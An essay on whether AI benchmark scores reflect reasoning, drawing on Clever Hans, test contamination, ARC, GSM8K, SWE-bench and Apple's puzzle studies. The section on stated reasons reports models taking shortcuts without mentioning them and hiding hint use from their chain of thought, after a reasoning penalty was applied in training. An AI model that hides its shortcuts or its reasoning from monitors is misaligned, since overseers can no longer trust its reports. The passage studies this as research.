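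Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Observers timed the two movements with stopwatches, and Pfungst estimated that the horse reacted about 0.3 seconds after the jerk. The timings were less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest.

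Pfungst found more convincing evidence by making the movements on purpose. When he lowered his head a little, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. The cue also explained the horse's mistakes. If the head jerk came a moment late, Hans tapped once too often, which spectators had taken for a small arithmetic error.

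The same method works for other test-takers. The researcher removes the suspected cue, keeps the question and sees whether the test-taker still succeeds. If not, the researcher supplies the cue without the question to check whether the cue explains the earlier success. Hans's taps did measure a real ability, but it was seeing movements that most people missed, not doing arithmetic.

### The ARC puzzles

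The format of a question can give a language model cues that the examiner never intended, as the examiner's head movements did for Clever Hans. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, is a good place to look for such cues. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

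Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure fluid reasoning, so the solver has to infer a rule from a handful of examples instead of recalling one. To compare machines and people fairly, he made the puzzles depend only on knowledge he considered close to innate, such as objects, small numbers, and simple geometry. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) quotes his claim that ARC can measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence".

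One puzzle in their study shows rows of coloured cells, each followed by a single cell. One person described the rule as picking the colour in the middle. The AI models usually receive a puzzle as text, with a digit for each colour. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, gave a different rule: find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This odd rule fitted all the examples and produced the right answer. The invented rows below show how that can happen.

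| Row | Middle number | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 4 7 4 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 1 9 | 1 | 6 |

A solver that saw only the first two rows could not tell the rules apart, and neither could an examiner who marked only the answers. The rules differ on the third row. Claude's rule also depends on which digit stands for which colour, and that choice is arbitrary.

Scores on ARC have risen quickly. The best entry in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of the private puzzles, and soon afterwards a preview of OpenAI's o3 model solved 88% of a different set. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. High scores on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, took a little longer. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03%, but Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the results released on 4 December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

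ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a different setup, a "provider adapter", according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100% with an adapter, Faisal reports.

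The difference may have more to do with memory than with reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense old text to save space. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. So a model can score low with the standard harness because it loses track of earlier moves, even if it reasons well about what it can still see.

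### The rules behind the answers

High scores on ARC don't show which kind of rule the models are using. To find out, Beger and colleagues asked three models from 2025 to state a rule as well as produce a grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler problems built around ideas such as "inside and outside", and took human answers and rules from an earlier study. They sorted the rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples. Four of the researchers independently sorted a sample of 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on about 85% of the rules on average.

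The table gives the results for puzzles presented as text, with the models allowed to run code. The last four columns break down only the correct grids.

| | Grids correct (%) | Intended rule (%) | Unintended rule (%) | Rule that didn't fit (%) | Unclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
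| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

The model o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or didn't fit, compared with 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been unintended, the total for people would be 26%, close to o3's. That seems unlikely, and among the rules the researchers could classify, the figure for people is 9%. A bigger problem is that the people saw coloured pictures while the models read digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. The comparison therefore changes the test-taker and the method at the same time, which is the kind of problem Campbell and Fiske described.

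The unintended rules seem to work less well. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two, which fitted every example but gave the wrong grid. Combining the study's figures for right and wrong grids shows that o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures are almost the same.

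Beger and colleagues also ran a small experiment much like Pfungst's. They replaced the puzzles' ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "@", which removed any cue from numerical order without changing the puzzles themselves. On the original ARC puzzles, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, its average accuracy over the two runs fell from about 23% to 15%. They concluded that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits.

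That is probably part of the explanation, but the model kept more than four-fifths of its success on the original puzzles, whereas Hans fell from 98% to 8%. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, just as blinkers might have been uncomfortable for a horse. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a better test, because the grids would look as familiar as before.

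When the models saw pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. Accuracy fell to 29.2% for o3, 6.9% for Claude and 5.8% for Gemini, but o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, Claude for 14.4% and Gemini for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or failed to draw the answer that their own rule required. Messick called such obstacles irrelevant difficulty. Part of the drop came from pictures making the rules harder to find, since o3 stated the intended rule for about 57% of the puzzles in text form.

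### Stated reasons as evidence of process

All this assumes that the rule a model states is the one it used. Von Osten, for example, was honest but wrong about his own part in Hans's answers. He thought the horse could hear him silently speaking the question to himself, and his tests seemed to support this. When he blocked the supposed sound, for instance by holding a placard in front of his mouth, Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong. When he let it through, Hans got all 28 right. But Pfungst repeated the tests and found that Hans did just as well when nobody even thought the question. Von Osten had apparently been moving his head in line with what he expected to happen.

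In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately say what they are attending to while they work on a problem, and that saying it aloud need not change how they solve it. They put less trust in what people say afterwards, or when a researcher asks them for reasons, because people may then work out a plausible explanation instead of remembering what they did. A person's report will also leave out anything they never attended to, such as a slight jerk of the head.

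By that standard, the rules in the ARC study are fairly weak evidence for both the people and the models, because the researchers asked for an explanation rather than a running commentary. But Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, including cases where the grid was wrong. A rule that predicts a particular mistake is better evidence than one that only accompanies a right answer, though the match still doesn't prove that the rule came first. The models' rules also weren't very stable. When each model tried 48 puzzles three times, its rules fell into the same group all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles.

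A chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud, but it can still leave out what influenced the answer. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. Among the cases where a model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. This is Pfungst's second step, in which the researcher supplies a known cue and checks whether the test-taker reports it.

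Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (earning a high score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

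The run was small, and Google didn't use it to make any product. But in a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the decline. A researcher who read only the chains of thought would have believed the model was becoming more honest, because detecting the rise in silent shortcuts requires examining the solutions too.

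Newer models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. If so, its chain of thought is a less complete record than those of earlier models, so experiments that change the question become more important.

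### Whether an unintended route is still reasoning

An unfamiliar method can still be reasoning. Beger and colleagues call the unintended rules different from the ones people tend to find, not incorrect. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. Sorting shapes by size and removing the first two can fit that description. Hans had no such steps leading from 3 and 4 to 7, and he couldn't find the answer when his questioner didn't know it.

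Marking such a rule wrong is also somewhat arbitrary, because any few examples fit many rules and the designers decide which one counts. They can appeal to simplicity, since "remove the top and bottom objects" is much shorter than Gemini's version, but simplicity depends partly on how the solver sees the puzzle. Someone looking at digits would naturally think of "the second smallest number", which has no meaning for someone looking at colours.

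The objection refutes the claim that models with unintended rules aren't reasoning at all. It doesn't support Chollet's stronger claim that ARC measures a *humanlike* form of intelligence, which depends on whether the solver uses the ideas that people use. Nor does it show that the unintended rules are reliable, since they often failed on the next grid.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, provide some evidence that models form abstractions of their own. They generated 1,600 new puzzles and examined how several models with publicly available weights represented them internally. The representations grouped puzzles by what the solver had to do, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the rules were otherwise very different, and much less by the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside". This pattern fits a solver that has general ideas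 but divides the puzzles up differently from people, though the models may not use this grouping to reach their answers.

Each of these puzzles also came with ten test grids instead of the usual few, which makes it harder to succeed with a rule that works only by luck. The most accurate model got 63% of individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of those failures were probably mistakes in applying a correct rule. Scores alone can't distinguish these mistakes from failures caused by a wrong rule, so a researcher would again have to ask for the rule or change the puzzle.

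## Mathematics and coding benchmarks whose answers can be remembered

A language model may already have a test's answers in its weights because its training text included the test. Researchers call this contamination. It is an example of what Messick called irrelevant easiness, and school examiners had to deal with it long before language models existed.

Examiners care about secrecy because a test is a sample. If a pupil spells 18 of 20 words correctly, the teacher assumes that the pupil could spell about nine in ten words of similar difficulty. But if the list leaks and the pupil memorises it, the score only measures how well the pupil knows those 20 words. The teacher can check for this by giving an equivalent form, a second list of equally hard words that the pupil hasn't seen. A good speller will do about as well on both lists, but a pupil who memorised the first will do worse on the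 second.

### Fresh tests in a school district

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, used this method in a large, poor urban district in the United States that published its schools' test results. Its third-graders had taken the same commercial test every spring since 1987. The researchers gave random groups of them one of three other tests. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* describes these as a parallel form of the familiar test, a different test the district had used before, and a new test of the same content with different kinds of question.

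| Other test | Mathematics result compared with the familiar test |
|---|---|
| Parallel form | No difference (78th percentile on both) |
| The district's old test | About 6 months of schooling lower in the median school |
| New test with other kinds of question | 15 percentile points, or about 7 months, lower |

Children did just as well on the parallel form, which didn't count either, so the gaps probably weren't caused by children trying less hard on a test that doesn't count. The researchers also allowed for the new test's harder questions by giving it to pupils in two other districts. The gaps were smaller in reading, where the median school did no worse on the old test than on the familiar one.

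Since the pupils did equally well on the parallel form, they can't have memorised many particular questions. They had apparently prepared for the kind of question on the familiar test, which helped them much less when the questions looked different. A new form of a test therefore detects memorised answers but can miss preparation for one kind of question.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* surveys the evidence that high stakes inflate scores and disputes the idea. It objects that neither the district nor the tests are named.

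That complaint is fair, because nobody can repeat the study. Koretz and colleagues had promised the district confidentiality, and another district withdrew because it feared being identified. The study is still good evidence about one district's third-graders, because it used random groups and a parallel form.

### School word problems

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to work out how many pages he writes in a year. By mid-2024 the best models were getting more than 95% of the test questions right. Anyone could download the questions and answers, so they could easily have ended up in the models' training data.

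Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a new version of the GSM8K test, called GSM1k, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. A second person then solved the problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. They kept 1,205 problems, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

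Three checks suggested that the GSM8K and GSM1k problem sets were equally hard. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two older models, trained on text from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models did up to 8 points worse on GSM1k, and almost every version of Phi and Mistral did worse. The leading models showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to protect only its largest model from contamination. More likely, the larger model could solve the problems whether or not it had seen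 them.

A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K doesn't prove that a model memorised the questions, either. The gap could also appear if developers released whichever version of the model happened to do best on GSM8K. Because GSM1k imitates GSM8K so closely, it has the same limitation as the parallel form in the school study. A model trained on thousands of similar word problems could do well on both sets and still fail on problems of another kind.

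### Changing the names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 different ways. For example, a question about Maya's 4 boxes of 6 pencils might become one about Omar's 7 boxes of 9. The method is the same, but a remembered answer would be wrong. They also made a version in which each question had an extra clause that didn't affect the answer.

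| Model | Original 100 questions (%) | Altered questions (%) | With an extra clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

GSM-Symbolic hypothesised from its results that the language models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

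Many of the drops in the middle column are too small to support that. A model that gets 88 of 100 questions right could easily have got 82 or 94 on another 100 of the same kind, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop might be chance. The original analysis treated the score on the 100 questions as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, uses the study as an example of why such comparisons need proper statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions, which they don't accept.

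The altered questions may also have been harder. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models with a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight showed a significant change in performance. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect for half of those eight. Apple's researchers had anticipated the objection about larger numbers and shown that two of the models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But adding two numbers on their own is easier than adding them within a word problem.

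About four models still show a drop that neither chance nor larger numbers explains. This is some evidence that certain small models depended on familiar questions, but little evidence about language models in general.

The drops in the last column are far too large to be due to chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. A person might also wonder whether the size mattered, since the problem mentions it.

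*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this explanation in 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer Claude models. Apple hadn't released its extra clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, which produced much the same drop. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the drop was at most 2 points, which could be chance. GPT-4o was in both studies, so newer models can't fully explain the smaller drop. However, GPT-5.5 may have kept the clauses that models easily ignore, so the result would be more convincing if people had sorted them.

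### Qwen and the MATH-500 problems

A lower score on new questions is indirect evidence that a model remembered the old ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for more direct evidence in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models the opening of a problem from MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems, and let them continue.

One problem begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it with the original wording, which asks how many such *n* make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question about divisors.

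Thousands of sensible problems could begin that way, so mathematical skill alone can't tell a solver how the examiner's question continues. A solver who often reproduces the exact wording must therefore have seen it before. The researchers repeated the test with newer problems to make sure that the endings weren't just easy to predict. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the last two columns averaged over 16 attempts.

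| Problem set | Wording completed exactly from the first 60% (%) | Right answer from the whole problem (%) | Right answer from the first 40% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 68.5 | 31.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 14.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 9.5 | 3.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, so most of them weren't predictable.

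The two AIME rows are the most revealing. The AIME is an American school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. On the 2024 contest, the model kept about three-quarters of its score when it saw less than half of each problem. On the 2025 contest, which took place after Qwen2.5 came out, its score fell to zero. Most of its right answers in 2024 apparently didn't depend on reading the whole question, whereas its few right answers in 2025 did. Each contest has only 30 problems, but the same contrast appears between MATH-500 and LiveMathBench.

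However, a model that recalls the rest of a problem may not remember the answer, and could instead work it out. So the 31% for MATH-500 doesn't mean that the model had memorised 31% of the answers, and the 68.5% can't be divided neatly into recall and reasoning.

### Training with random rewards

The study's other experiment tried to explain a puzzling result from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model answers a question several times, a program rewards the right answers, and the training makes similar answers more likely. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama hardly improved. Wu and colleagues confirmed this and considered two explanations. Random rewards might help Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised, or Qwen might be so good at mathematics that almost any training helped.

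If Qwen's general skill explained why random rewards helped, they should also help on problems it had never seen. To test this, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps. On 5-step and 10-step problems, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems. When the researchers reversed the rewards, performance collapsed.

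Random rewards can have an effect because the training rule limits how far each update may change a word's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a word with a probability of .50 can move between .40 and .60, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel. A word at .85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit does not restrain upward pushes. On balance, random rewards strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write, which for MATH-500 would include remembered answers.

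This experiment is weaker evidence than the completed problems. Besides being new, its problems were long calculations, while those in MATH-500 are contest problems. The reward was also different, because it gave partial credit for close answers (200.5 would earn about 0.75 if the true value were 200). The mechanism would also strengthen any confident answer, including one the model had worked out. Random rewards on newer contest problems would be a fairer comparison.

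Much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 after training also came from the model getting used to the standard chat format, rather than from memory or mathematical ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 72.2% right on a single attempt when it received the bare question, but only 50.6% when the question came in that format.

### SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks have the same problem, because programmers publish their solutions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software engineers removed unsuitable problems from a larger set.

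In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It said it stopped because many of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs and the leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. As a result, it wrote, higher scores increasingly reflected "how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time".

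At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For instance, one hidden test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the problem description. Because the review covered only problems that were hard for o3, the share of flawed problems in the full set is probably lower. But even if all the others were sound, about 82 of the 500 would be flawed. If no model could solve those fairly, the highest score a model could earn fairly would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

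To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce parts of some repairs or descriptions, and Gemini did so for one problem from its identification number alone. GPT-5 knew the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. The examples show that contamination occurred, but not how many of the 500 problems it affected.

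The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that isn't in the description, a skilled programmer will usually fail, but a model that remembers the original fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its chain of thought mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the software version that had introduced it. A higher score on such problems can reflect better memory rather than better programming.

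OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The same search found much less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete repair.

### Problems with no published answer

A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers may still be able to reason, but its score on that benchmark is no longer evidence that it can. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500 but could still learn to do longer calculations than before.

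The clearest evidence of reasoning comes from problems that nobody had solved. One was the invariant subspace problem, which concerns rules for moving the points of a space. If ordinary space rotates around a vertical axis, every point on the axis stays on it, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator (one kind of rule) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) must have an invariant subspace other than the single point at the centre and the whole space.

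In December 2026 Anthropic released a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. The paper is five pages long, according to *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026). An internal Claude model found a rule with no invariant subspace, and the company's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the computer-readable version, which passed three separate proof-checking programs. The audit also confirmed that the proof concerns Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so a proof about those would not have been new.

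The model can't have remembered this answer, because no answer existed before. It probably remembered a lot of relevant mathematics, including the earlier counterexamples, but so would any mathematician working on the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a novel goal, and the proof meets that definition. Their hypothesis may have been right about some models in 2024, but it is not true of language models in general.

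Results are harder to interpret when a person and a model work together, because the result alone doesn't show how much of the reasoning each did. For example, ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic claims to have solved a famous problem with Claude's help.

None of this makes the old scores more trustworthy. A different model completed the MATH-500 questions from the one that solved the invariant subspace problem, and reasoning in one model isn't evidence of reasoning in another. A published proof is also a selected success, so it shows that a model can solve a very hard problem. Without a count of the failures, it doesn't show how often the model succeeds, which is the kind of rate a benchmark score is meant to give.

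Finding out which of a model's benchmark answers came from memory requires new problems of the same difficulty. A later proof by the same model can't show this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score fell from 18.3% on the 2024 AIME to 6.9% on the 2025 AIME. The 2025 contest may have been somewhat harder, but the lower score is the better estimate of what the model could work out for itself.

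## Conservation tasks and the Tower of Hanoi, where failure may not mean inability

A test-taker can look more able than it is because it remembers the answers, or less able because of obstacles that Messick called irrelevant difficulty. Psychologists therefore distinguish ability, which is what someone can do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. Developmental psychologists argued for years about whether young children failed a task with two rows of counters because they lacked the ability or because something else hurt their performance.

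### Piaget's counters and the naughty teddy

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget showed children two evenly spaced rows with the same number of counters in each. After a child agreed that the numbers were the same, Piaget spread out one row or pushed it together and asked again. Children under about seven usually said that the longer row had more. Understanding that changing the spacing doesn't change the number is called conservation of number.

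Piaget concluded that these children lacked a kind of logic. According to JoVE, which publishes filmed demonstrations of experiments, he thought they had no mental rules for relating one property to another, so they concentrated on what had changed and ignored what hadn't. This was a reasonable inference, because the children could see every counter, had just given the right answer, and tended to choose the longer row rather than answer at random.

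But in ordinary conversation, someone who gets an answer, deliberately changes something and then repeats the question usually expects a different answer. A child might reasonably decide that the second question was about the length of the rows, because the adult had changed it.

James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson tested this idea in *Conservation Accidents* (1974) with 80 children aged between four and six. Each child did number and length tasks in two versions. In one, the experimenter rearranged the materials on purpose, as Piaget had. In the other, a "naughty" teddy bear escaped from its box and messed them up, apparently by accident. When the change was deliberate, 13 children (16%) passed, compared with 50 (about 63%) when the teddy made it. So at least 37 children passed the teddy version but failed the deliberate one. JoVE's demonstration with 20 children produced similar results,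 with 12% and 62% correct.

Chris Moore and Douglas Frye replied in 1986 that children might have answered correctly because the teddy distracted them from the counters. The right answer was always the one the child had already given, so a child who watched only the teddy could repeat it and be right. Moore and Frye therefore had the teddy actually add or remove a counter, which made the earlier answer wrong, and children tended to miss this change too. Some of the 50 children may therefore have passed without understanding conservation, and the share who did understand it was probably between 16% and 63%.

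Samuel and Bryant tested the effect of the repeated question without using a distracting bear. ShortCutsTV's teaching notes, *Spring 2011 Samuel Bryant* (2017), describe how they dropped the first question and asked only after the experimenter had changed the materials. Children did better than on Piaget's version at most ages and with most materials, so the repeated question had probably misled some of them. But older children did better on all the tasks, which supports Piaget's view that reasoning develops with age.

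### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple drew a conclusion about language models that resembled Piaget's about children. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The team used puzzles instead of published mathematics problems, partly to avoid contamination and partly to increase the difficulty without changing the rules.

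The first of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The second was to swap two groups of checkers along a line, and the third was to rearrange stacks of blocks. In the fourth, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

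The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. One illegal move made the whole attempt wrong. Each model tried each size of puzzle 25 times.

Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but every model's accuracy fell to about zero as the puzzles got harder. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks and failed completely from 8 disks up. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and none with 9. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were far from their length limit. Giving them a procedure for solving the puzzle made almost no difference.

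Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed "generalizable reasoning capabilities" and might face fundamental barriers. According to Quanta Magazine, this criticism was prominent, and soon afterwards reasoning models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### How many moves fit in an answer

To move a tower of N disks, a solver has to move the N − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves, then M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, so two disks take 3, three take 7, and N disks take 2ᴺ − 1.

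Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a critical reply written mostly by Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. Apple let Claude and DeepSeek generate at most 64,000 tokens, enough for about 6,400 moves.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
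| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

At this rate a complete answer fits for 12 disks but not for 13. A model that wrote the whole list once in its chain of thought and again in its answer would run out of room at 12. The first version of Apple's study included towers of more than 12 disks, on which a model was certain to score zero however well it reasoned. The revised version drops them.

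### Failures below the limit

The limit can't explain the failures at 8 or 9 disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before reaching it. Lawsen attributes these earlier failures to models cutting their answers short because the full list of moves would be long. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

That would explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for 8 disks, and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for 10. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a similar failure by a small model, Qwen3-4B, with 7 disks. At move 23 it put disk 5 on disk 3. It stopped at move 63 and reported that the puzzle was solved, although a solution takes at least 127 moves.

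In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, so the length of a single answer was probably not the main cause. Occasional slips could still have been the main cause, because solving the puzzle with 8 disks takes at least 255 legal moves across all the answers.

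In the same study, two copies of the model took turns and did worse than one copy alone. They mostly followed the rules, but they moved back and forth between legal positions and never reached the goal. This looks more like a failure of planning than a slip, and is some of the better evidence for Apple's interpretation.

The river-crossing test had a more basic fault, because some of its puzzles have no solution. Apple used a boat for three in the larger puzzles, and six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that size without breaking the rules. The models scored zero on these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them, but point out that most of the models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

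When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini easily solved the one with 100 pairs and a boat for four but had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is long but simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires. The other models' failures with three pairs still count, however, because Apple hadn't tested Gemini.

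### Knowing a method and carrying it out

Lawsen's other objection is that when a full transcript is scored, one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi and gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the other moves. Its chance of a perfect answer is 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 73% for 5 disks, 28% for 7, 8% for 8 and 0.6% for 9. A graph of these scores would show a collapse, even though the model knows the method equally well at every size. To solve the 10-disk puzzle half the time, it would need to get 99.93% of its moves right.

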